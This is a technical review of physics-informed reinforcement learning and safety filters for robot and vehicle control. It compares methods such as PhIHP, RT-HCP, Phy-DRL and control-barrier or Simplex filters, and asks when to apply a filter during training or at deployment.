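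PhIHP therefore scores only 660 sequences per action, compared with about 3,200 for TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. On a laptop processor, PhIHP took 6 to 11 milliseconds per action, TD-MPC took about 39, and a TD3 policy without a planner took 0.1.

### Results on six simulated tasks

The researchers added friction to six standard simulations and gave PhIHP the equations without it. They trained each method ten times per task. The table shows the average return and the number of real steps (in thousands) each method needed to reach 90% of its own best performance.

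| Task | Return: PhIHP | TD-MPC | TD3 | Steps: PhIHP | TD-MPC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −263 | −276 | −229 | 2 | 26 | 86 |
| Pendulum swing-up | −356 | −395 | −368 | 5 | 28 | 57 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 432 | 464 | 5 | 23 | 108 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 453 | 460 | 354 | 5 | 76 | 27 |
| Acrobot | −138 | −249 | −237 | 5 | 10 | 233 |
| Acrobot swing-up | 371 | 373 | 119 | 15 | 135 | 500 |

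The clearest result is that PhIHP needed less real data: TD-MPC needed 2 to 15 times as much, and TD3 needed 5 to 47 times as much. The measure is imperfect, because a method that stops improving early at a poor score looks efficient, as TD3 does on the cart-pole swing-up. The researchers also set the amount of data PhIHP used for each task, and an engineer with a new machine wouldn't know the right amount in advance.

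The differences in return are less certain. In the paper's statistical tests, PhIHP beat TD-MPC on cart-pole and Acrobot, lost narrowly on the cart-pole swing-up, and did not differ significantly on the other three tasks. It beat TD3 on every task except Pendulum. But the test statistics correspond to about 100 results per method, so the tests seem to treat ten episodes from each of ten trained agents as independent. Episodes from the same agent share its faults, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

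The researchers also tested a planner that had the exact equations, including friction, but no policy or value function. On Acrobot it scored −500, the worst possible result, because the goal lay beyond its 30-step horizon and even a perfect model could not make up for the missing value function. PhIHP scored −138 while planning only four steps ahead.

TD3 trained inside the physics-informed model performed about as well as TD3 trained on up to 500,000 real steps. TD3 trained inside a purely learned model, without the physics equation, did much worse. On the pendulum swing-up, the purely learned model predicted unfamiliar states badly even when its agent performed as well as the agent using the physics-informed model. Such errors compound over the simulated trajectories used to train a policy, whereas a planner restarts its predictions from a measured state at every step.

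These tests suit the method well because friction was the only part of the motion missing from the equation. The researchers left larger gaps between the equation and the real system to future work, and they did not change the system after training.

### When planning takes longer than the control period

*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) adapts PhIHP to learn directly on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. The motor has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. The known equation leaves out friction, motor delays and the pull of a sensor cable, and its parameters are approximate. RT-HCP trains its policy on real data as well as generated data.

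The motor needs a new voltage every 20 milliseconds, but planning takes 36. If the controller planned one action at a time, the motor would have to repeat an old command or go without one. RT-HCP therefore plans several actions at once and stores them in a buffer. The motor takes one every 20 milliseconds while the planner prepares the next batch. If planning takes time $T$ and the control period is $\Delta t$, the smallest workable batch is

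$$d=\left\lfloor\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For RT-HCP, $d=2$.

The drawback is that each action relies on an older measurement. When the planner measures the state, two actions are still in the buffer. It uses the model to predict where those actions will leave the pendulum and plans the next two from there. The measurement is 40 milliseconds old when the first new action starts and 60 milliseconds old when the second one does. The table gives these ages for all the methods tested, assuming the smallest batch.

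| Method | Planning horizon | Computing time | Actions per batch | Age of measurement when an action starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 16 ms | 1 | Up to 20 ms |
| RT-HCP | 5 steps | 36 ms | 2 | 40–60 ms |
| TD-MPC with buffer | 5 steps | 47 ms | 3 | 60–100 ms |
| PETS with buffer | 15 steps | 156 ms | 8 | 160–300 ms |

PETS plans with several learned models but has no policy or value function.

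Old measurements do no harm if the model can predict the present state exactly. Otherwise they reduce the model error that the controller can tolerate. Take the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$ and the cautious policy $u=-0.5x$, which is stable for $0<b<4$ when it sees the current state. Suppose it sees a state that is one step old and predicts the missing step by assuming $b=1$. Then

$$u_{t+1}=-0.5\,(x_t+u_t),$$

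and the system is stable only for $0<b<3$. With a state two steps old, the upper limit falls to about 2.56. If $b$ really is 1, the delay makes no difference once the controller is running.

El Asri and colleagues trained every method for 200,000 steps on the real pendulum. RT-HCP needed 60,000 steps, or 20 minutes of operation, to reach a reward high enough to complete the task. TD-MPC needed 33 minutes and TD3 needed 53. After training, RT-HCP swung the pendulum up in 1.67 seconds on average, compared with 2.28 for TD-MPC and 2.45 for TD3.

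These results are encouraging because they come from hardware, but each method had only one training run. The confidence intervals come from ten trials of the same trained agent, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with retraining. The difference in swing-up time between RT-HCP and TD-MPC is small compared with the variation between trials, and TD-MPC earned about as much reward as RT-HCP by the end of training.

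PETS never completed the task, although its predictions were more accurate than TD-MPC's. El Asri and colleagues attribute this failure to its long computing time. That is plausible, but PETS also has no value function, so it needs a longer horizon, which slows planning. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

Large neural policies can face the same problem even without a planner, because they may take several control periods to compute an output. *FutureRTC* (2026) tests robot policies at delays of up to 20 steps and trains on randomly chosen delays so that one policy can handle all of them. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) addresses inference delay by adding intermediate states and actions when fine-tuning general-purpose robot policies.

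### Adding a learned policy to a fixed controller

Residual reinforcement learning needs no search at deployment. As in the vehicle controller described earlier, a learned policy $\pi_\theta$ adds to the command of a fixed controller $\pi_H$ from the start of training:

$$u_t=\pi_H(s_t)+\pi_\theta(s_t).$$

*Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it at about the same time, one led by Johannink and the other by Silver.

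Johannink and colleagues, in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), had a real robot arm insert a block between two others without tipping them over. The hand-designed controller worked well when the gap was wide enough. When the blocks' positions varied, it succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials, but combining it with a learned policy raised that to 15. The policy learned to nudge the blocks gently into place, which would have been hard to program by hand. Training took only about 8,000 samples and three hours because the fixed controller already supplied the general path.

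The fixed part does not have to contain a dynamics model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs and Natural Rewards* (2019), the fixed part moves the gripper towards the goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Phy-DRL uses the same physical model to derive the fixed part and to design the reward.

### Phy-DRL's reward and safety condition

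Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a linear approximation of the system, $s_{k+1}=As_k+Ba_k$. The fixed controller is $Fs_k$, and the total command is

$$a_k=\pi_\theta(s_k)+Fs_k.$$

The function $V(s)=s^\top Ps$ measures the distance from the target state. The states with $V\le1$ form the safety envelope, which lies entirely within the limits set for the system. An optimisation program computes $F$ and $P$ together to make the envelope as large as possible. It also ensures that, in the linear model, the fixed controller alone multiplies $V$ by less than a chosen number $\alpha<1$ at every step.

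The safety part of the reward is

$$r_k=s_k^\top\bar A^\top P\bar A\,s_k-s_{k+1}^\top P\,s_{k+1},\qquad \bar A=A+BF.$$

The first term is the value of $V$ that the linear model predicts for the next state under the fixed controller alone, and the second is the value actually reached. The policy therefore earns reward for ending each step closer to the target than the linear model predicts. Another part of the reward can cover other aims, such as saving energy.

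The system stays safe if $r_k\ge\alpha-1$ at every step. Since the predicted value is at most $\alpha V(s_k)$,

$$V(s_{k+1})\le\alpha V(s_k)-r_k\le\alpha V(s_k)+1-\alpha\le1$$

whenever $V(s_k)\le1$. A system that starts in the envelope therefore never leaves it.

Stability requires a stronger condition. If $r_k>(\alpha-1)V(s_k)$ at every step away from the target, the same argument gives $V(s_{k+1})<V(s_k)$, so the system keeps moving closer to the target. $V$ will approach zero if the system and the policy also respond continuously to the state. Without that continuity, $V$ could keep falling but level off above zero.

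Cao and colleagues use $\alpha=0.98$ for a cart-pole. With this value, the safety condition allows $V$ to exceed the linear prediction by at most 0.02 in one step. The stability condition is stricter near the target, allowing an excess of less than 0.002 at $V=0.1$.

Cao and colleagues' "mathematically provable safety guarantee" is conditional. Training encourages a high $r_k$ without enforcing either bound, and the safety bound must hold throughout the envelope, not just in the states tested. They acknowledge that they do not yet have a practical way to check this. An engineer can at least calculate $r_k$ from two successive measurements and log it to see when the condition failed in operation.

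### Experiments with Phy-DRL

In the simulated cart-pole test, the linear model omitted friction and used a small-angle approximation for the pole. The fixed controller alone failed even from a starting state inside the envelope. After 50,000 training steps, adding the learned policy kept the system inside the envelope from the tested starting states. A policy trained without the fixed controller could not do this after 200,000 steps.

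Cao and colleagues also tried using the linear model to predict states during learning, but this slowed Phy-DRL, which then needed 75,000 steps. The model was accurate enough to give a useful starting controller but too inaccurate to help as a predictor.

Phy-DRL was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with limits on body height, heading and forward speed. It kept the robot within those limits in four tests on snow and wet roads, while a purely learned policy trained for ten times as many steps broke them every time. In the two faster tests, however, the robot under Phy-DRL was outside the safety envelope for part of the run, where the theorem does not apply.

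The design of the reward made a smaller difference. A more common reward, $V(s_k)-V(s_{k+1})$, also rewards the policy for progress that the fixed controller would make anyway. Cao and colleagues compared the two rewards over a million training steps, ending an episode after 10,200 steps or when the robot fell. Training with their reward took an average of 351 episodes instead of 376 for one network design, and 348 instead of 409 for another. A robot that never fell would have needed about 98, so the robot still fell many times during training.

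In a later paper, *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Cao, Sha and colleagues started training episodes at the edge of the envelope, where a small mistake is most likely to break a limit. In one cart-pole comparison, 1 of 170 training episodes failed, compared with 154 when the starting states were random.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The random states came from a four-dimensional box around the envelope, which is an ellipsoid and fills at most 31% of the box. So at least 69% of the random starts were outside the envelope, and many were physically impossible to recover from. The final policies give better evidence, because the one trained from the edge was safe from a much larger set of starting states.

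The fixed controller was also still necessary. On a simulated two-dimensional drone, a policy trained from the edge without it had no safe starting states after 400 episodes. Cao and colleagues also transferred a Phy-DRL policy to a real four-legged robot, but they provide a video instead of failure rates.

### Errors that both parts share

Training the policy with the fixed controller running avoids the problem Han and colleagues raised about adding a disturbance observer after training, because the policy has already learned how the combined system responds. But whether it learns to correct the controller's errors depends on where it trains.

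In the earlier system $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$, a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can spoil a fixed controller that works. If the fixed controller is $u=-0.5x$ and the true value of $b$ is 2, the controller reaches the target in one step, so a policy trained on the real system learns to add nothing. A policy trained in a simulator with $b=1$ learns to add another $-0.5x$. On the real system, the combined command $u=-x$ then sends the state from 1 to −1 and back indefinitely.

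Phy-DRL's cart-pole policy was closer to the favourable case. Its simulator included the nonlinear motion that the linear model left out, so the policy could learn to compensate for it. But the linear model also determines the shape of the envelope. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if this model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the system inside it, in which case more training would not help.

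PhIHP is more exposed to model error because its policy, value function and planner all depend on one model. Fitting that model to real data reduces the risk, but errors can remain in states the data don't cover. If the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for a bad action in such a state, the policy may output that action and the planner may select it. Refitting the model later improves the planner immediately, but the policy and value function still need retraining.

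Switching off one part of Phy-DRL is also an unsafe fix. The fixed controller failed when it ran alone on the cart-pole, and the learned part has never run alone. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend running Phy-DRL inside the Simplex architecture, whose verified backup takes over when the system leaves the envelope. That backup must be able to recover from states outside the envelope, and engineers should not rely on the same linear model to verify it.

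## Safety filters in training or only at deployment

The verified backup that Cao and colleagues recommend for Phy-DRL is one kind of safety filter. Filters allow the most direct test of when to use a model, because an engineer can run the same filter in training, at deployment or in both without changing anything else. If the filter contains a dynamics model and runs only at deployment, the controller is semi-model-dependent.

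### Three kinds of filter

The Simplex architecture pairs the policy with a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. At each step, a monitor predicts the next state $\hat s'$ under the policy's action and applies

$$u=\begin{cases}\pi(s) & \text{if } \hat s'\in S_h,\\ u_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_b$ is the backup and $S_h$ is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system within every limit. Engineers can work out $S_h$ in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup from each predicted state. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation for a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright. The monitor simulates up to 100 steps of the backup and rejects the policy's torque if any simulated state breaks the limit. The accelerator's supervisor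 makes a similar switch.

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter requires $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, so $h$ can shrink no faster than an exponential decay and never becomes negative. For a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\|u-\pi(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

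When this problem has only one condition, a simple formula solves it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to filter the actions of thousands of simulated robots at once during training.

Predictive safety filters search for a safe plan instead. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use one on a drone. In its simplest form, the filter solves

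$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ \|u_0-\pi(x)\|^2$$

subject to

$$X_0=\{x\},\qquad X_{i+1}\supseteq\{\bar f(z,u_i)+w:\ z\in X_i,\ w\in W\},$$

$$X_i\subseteq X_c,\qquad u_i\in U_c,\qquad X_H\subseteq X_{\text{term}}.$$

Here $\bar f$ is the dynamics model, $W$ contains every model error the engineer allows for, and $X_i$ contains every state the system could be in after $i$ steps. $X_c$ and $U_c$ are the limits on states and actions. $X_{\text{term}}$ is a region in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The filter makes the smallest change to the current action that still leaves a safe plan and, like MPC, replans at every step. This takes more computation than a barrier filter but doesn't require finding a suitable $h$ first.

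### An unmodelled drift

For the system $\dot x=u$ with the limit $x\le1$, the barrier $h=1-x$ and $\alpha=1$, the barrier condition is $u\le1-x$. At $x=0.8$, the filter reduces a proposed action of 1 to 0.2. The permitted speed shrinks to zero as $x$ approaches 1, so the state never passes the limit.

Suppose the system also has a steady drift that the model leaves out, so that $\dot x=u+0.3$. If the policy keeps pushing, the filter passes on $u=1-x$ and the state follows $\dot x=1.3-x$. Starting from 0.8, the state crosses the limit after about half a second and settles at 1.3. Beyond the limit, the filter commands motion back towards it, but at 1.3 the commanded velocity is −0.3, which only cancels the drift.

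An engineer who knows that the drift never exceeds 0.3 can fix the filter by subtracting that bound, which gives $u\le1-x-0.3$. The table shows where the state then settles under a policy that keeps pushing toward the limit.

| Real drift | Original filter | Filter with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The margin reduces performance whenever the drift is smaller than its bound. Without drift, the margin prevents the system from holding any position between 0.7 and 1, although all of them are safe. The margin also fails if the bound is wrong, as the last row shows.

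A larger $\alpha$ reduces both the overshoot and the lost range. With $\alpha=10$, the original filter overshoots by 0.03 under a drift of 0.3. However, a digital filter with time step $\Delta t$ needs $\alpha\,\Delta t\le1$, or a single step could carry the state over the limit. A larger $\alpha$ also makes the filter brake closer to the limit, which is too late for a heavy machine. The engineer could also estimate the drift during operation, as L1 adaptive control does, and keep a margin only for the error in the estimate.

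Simplex can do worse than the barrier filter here. If its backup stops, which is safe in the model, the drift carries the state past 1 at a speed of 0.3, without settling. A predictive filter accounts for the drift through $W$. The filter in the drone simulations has a horizon of 0.4 seconds. Over that time, a drift of up to 0.3 in either direction makes the position uncertain by 0.12 each way, and the whole range of possible positions has to fit inside the limit.

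### How a policy and a filter can mismatch

Suppose the reward in this example grows as $x$ approaches 1, and the original filter runs during training without any drift. At $x=0.8$, proposals of 0.2, 1 and 100 all produce the same speed and the same reward. Since the reward doesn't favor the safe proposal, the policy may learn to push at full speed everywhere. If somebody then removes the filter, the policy will drive $x$ past the limit.

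Adding the filter only at deployment causes a different problem. Suppose a policy trained without it has learned to travel from 0 to 0.9 at a speed of 1 and stop there, which takes 0.9 seconds. This trip is safe, but the filter slows the system from the start, so it now takes 2.3 seconds. If the task has a two-second deadline, the system misses it only because of the filter. The machine can also chatter if the policy keeps trying to move forward and the filter keeps correcting it.

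An obvious way to keep the agent from relying on the filter is to train with the filter but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Experiments suggest this works if the penalty is large enough.

### Docking a spacecraft with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to study reliance on filters, which they call run-time assurance. They covered 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training variant, with ten training runs each. They tested every final policy 100 times, with the filter on and with it off.

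The harder tasks were to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from the target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

There were five training variants. Two had no filter, one with a penalty for breaking the speed limit and one without. Two had a filter, one with a penalty for each intervention and one without. The fifth also had a filter, but the algorithm recorded the filter's corrected action as if the policy had chosen it. The table gives results for PPO in two dimensions, with a Simplex filter and a barrier filter that both use safe sets defined in advance. "Speeding" is the average number of steps per run above the speed limit when the filter is off.

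| Training | Simplex: docked, filter on / off | Simplex: speeding | Barrier: docked, filter on / off | Barrier: speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% / 47% | 132 | 61% / 37% | 126 |
| No filter, penalty | 67% / 68% | 1 | 68% / 69% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% / 83% | 155 | 96% / 23% | 127 |
| Filter, penalty | 88% / 89% | 1 | 93% / 80% | 153 |
| Filter, corrected actions | 0% / 0% | 18 | 0% / 0% | 21 |

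The unpenalised agents trained with the barrier filter clearly relied on it, since their success rate fell from 96% to 23% without it. Those trained with the Simplex filter docked about as often without it, so they showed no dependence by the usual measure, a drop in return or success. But they still relied on it for safety, which can't always be seen from the success rate alone. Without the filter, they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

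The penalty stopped the speeding with Simplex but not with the barrier filter. Each step above the speed limit incurred a penalty of at least 0.1, compared with 0.001 for a step with an intervention. Test returns include both penalties, and the unpenalised Simplex agents averaged −22.5 with the filter on. Interventions and crashes alone could not account for such a low return, so the filter must have let the agents run slightly above the limit. The larger penalty would have given penalised agents behind the same filter good reason to slow down, which may explain why the results differed between the two filters.

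The penalised barrier agents averaged +1.8 with the filter on, so they must rarely have broken the limit, although the filter intervened on 199 steps per run. Those interventions lowered their score by only 0.2 in total. They docked in 512 steps on average, compared with 710 for the penalised Simplex agents. Relying on the filter was probably worth that small reduction. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

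The success rates in the table are noisier than they look. For agents trained without a filter, unfiltered success should not depend on which filter was used in later tests, but across the four two-dimensional experiments it ranged from 20% to 47% without a penalty and from 68% to 93% with a penalty. The difference between 1 and 150 steps of speeding is much stronger evidence.

Training PPO on corrected actions lowered its score even on the pendulum, to 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it. Every other variant scored above 980 either way. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the drop to too little exploration near the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point to a more basic problem, that algorithms like PPO learn only from the current policy's own choices and so must use the action it proposed rather than the corrected one. SAC can use corrected actions in principle, but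 the SAC agents almost never docked under any variant, partly because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty and no filter is generally best, but that engineers who need safety during training should use both a filter and a penalty. Filters helped PPO learn from fewer samples, especially when combined with a penalty. Agents trained with barrier filters docked successfully sooner, while those trained with Simplex filters reached high returns sooner, perhaps because Simplex intervenes only at the last moment and leaves the agent more room to explore.

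### Flying a drone near its limits

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested larger penalties. Their simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, with limits on position, speed, tilt and rotation. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would violate them. They trained the policies with PPO. A perfect score was 250.

They changed training in three ways, separately and together. They filtered the actions, subtracted a penalty of $\alpha\|u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{filtered}}\|^2$ from the reward, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training, the penalty made the flight smoother, and the safe starts sped up learning. All three together gave the best return. The table compares this combination with ordinary training, in which some policies paid a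 fixed penalty for each violation. The returns exclude all penalties.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filtered, $\alpha=0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
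| Filtered, $\alpha=100$ | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

Policies trained with the two weaker penalties flew well with the filter but were almost useless without it. At $\alpha=10$, the average return no longer depended on the filter, though individual returns varied far more without the filter (a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14). Every policy still broke limits without the filter, so even a large penalty did not replace it.

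Adding the filter only at deployment lowered the return modestly. The policy trained without the filter or a violation penalty lost 10% of its return when the filter was added, but some of its original return came from flying outside the limits, which no safe controller could match. The policy trained without the filter but with a violation penalty of 0.1 scored 210 with the filter added. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214, and both scores varied by about 14.

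Filtering during training had a larger effect on sample use. The fastest filtered variant passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer interactions than the fastest ordinary one. But each training step took about five times as long, so the filtered variant needed nearly three times as much computing. On a real drone, where each interaction takes time and may cause damage, needing fewer interactions would usually justify the extra computing.

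The violation figures overstate the filter's contribution, because ordinary training could start in states from which no controller could stay within the limits. Hamilton and colleagues had warned against this kind of comparison. When they repeated published tests of safe learning methods under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew each policy five times on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. Out of a possible 375, the policy trained without the filter scored 264 with no penalty for violations in training and 312 with a penalty of 1. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316. As in simulation, penalising violations during training removed most of the disadvantage of adding the filter only at deployment.

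### Removing the filter after training

Some engineers train with a safety filter so that they can remove it at deployment. Yang and colleagues do this for humanoid robots, because the onboard computers are limited and noisy sensors give the filter a poor estimate of the robot's state. Their filter models the robot, or its foot, as a point whose velocity it can set directly. Because they use this simple model only in training, their method is a form of physics-informed reinforcement learning.

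They penalise the policy for each unsafe proposal $v$ by adding

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^\top v+\alpha h,\ 0\big)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1$$

to the reward. The first term measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change it. In the earlier example, a proposal of 1 at $x=0.8$ breaks the condition by 0.8. With $\sigma=0.5$, the total is about −1.72. In their navigation task, they multiply this by 100, so the step would cost 172, whereas a step straight towards the goal at top speed earns 20. This is a much harsher penalty than the one in the docking experiments.

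In that task, a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. The filter-trained policy had never experienced a collision, and it had no penalty to teach it to avoid one. Training with both the filter and the penalty raised unfiltered success to 92.7%, but the penalty alone did almost as well. The gap widened when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, with 91.7% success for both together and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and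 sped up learning.

Even so, keeping the filter at deployment cut the combined method's failure rate from 7.3% to 1%. On hardware, a humanoid trained with the combined method avoided obstacles and climbed 30-centimetre stairs without a filter at deployment, while a policy trained without either component stumbled on the same stairs. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on a real robot, but they do not give failure rates.

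*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports an ablation of a filter and its penalty in controllers that choose how long to wait before their next command. Removing both shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole. It also left the cart-pole and a simulated drone further from their targets. Because the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, it can't separate their effects.

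### Keeping the filter on in both phases

Relying on the filter does no harm as long as the filter is always present and works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce the final return either. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which makes every unsafe action safe and leaves every safe action unchanged.

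A perfect filter leaves any safe policy unaltered, so the best return with the filter is at least as high as the best safe return. The filter also outputs only safe actions, so no policy run through it can exceed the best safe return. The two best returns are therefore equal, and a learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has also found the best safe policy.

The barrier filter in the earlier example is not perfect in this sense, because it slows the system long before the limit. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics never change, so it does not cover drift that begins after training. It applies only to policies trained and deployed with the same filter, which excludes filters added only at deployment.

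Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. Their best filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of two unfiltered methods. The violation count covers only the training of the task policy; the fallback policy had already been trained in a simulator.

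Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, made the comparison that the theorem leaves out. Two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter uses a network that estimates how safe each action is against the worst possible opponent, so it has no dynamics model at deployment. The question of when to add the filter is still the same.

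They trained policies with the filter and with four other safe-learning methods that did not use it, then tested those four methods with and without the filter at deployment. In the symmetric game, adding the filter only at deployment raised the share of games without a violation by 3 to 22 percentage points. Win rates changed by −5 to +7 points and never exceeded 54%, compared with 76.5% for the policy trained with the filter.

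In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. The best of the four other methods ends a training episode as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule. Adding the filter at deployment cut this method's win rate from 68% to 46% and made it no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. This is the best evidence here for training with the filter. All methods used the same learning algorithm, network and training schedule, with five training runs each.

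Their hardware trials are less informative about when to add the filter. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven of ten attacks against a human defender, and the others scored in at most five. But the others ran without any filter, so the trials don't separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with it. *FAITH* (2026) takes the same approach to training but keeps improving the filter while the policy learns, and does not add a safety penalty to the reward.

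### When a late filter works well

The objection to late filters matters less when a policy is already competent and rarely needs correction. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from spilling a bag of sweets. The researchers applied it to two policies that had learned from human demonstrations without the filter. It made the weaker policy safer and did not interfere unnecessarily with the stronger one.

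*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports a larger test in which a filter was added, only at deployment, to policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The filter used an exact simulator to predict the results of actions. Safety rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one of them, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, as 122 of 500 episodes became safe and 7 became unsafe. An exact simulator is the best case, since errors in a real robot's model would sometimes cause the filter to allow the wrong action.

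Adding a safety filter only at deployment seems to do little harm when safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide, as they do when an arm moves objects around a table. In the touchdown game, winning requires manoeuvring at speed close to the opponent and the edge of the field, so a policy trained without the filter constantly conflicts with it.

### When the filter is wrong

One docking experiment shows the effect of a bad filter. In three dimensions, a barrier filter that relied on simulating the backup overrode the PPO policy on almost every step. An agent trained without the filter, but with a penalty for speeding, docked in 80% of tests with the filter off and 3% with it on. Switching the filter off would immediately restore its performance. Agents trained with the same filter docked in about 3% of tests with it on and never with it off, so they would have needed retraining.

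The bound on model error can cause less obvious faults. For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a largest prediction error of 0.1267, but it came from a few outliers, and using it as the bound would have made the filter very cautious. They instead used the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.0515. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, when it could not find a plan within them. Both choices are sensible for getting a drone to fly, but they mean that the filter's formal guarantee does not cover the largest errors already measured on that drone. They list violations during training but give no count for the real flights.
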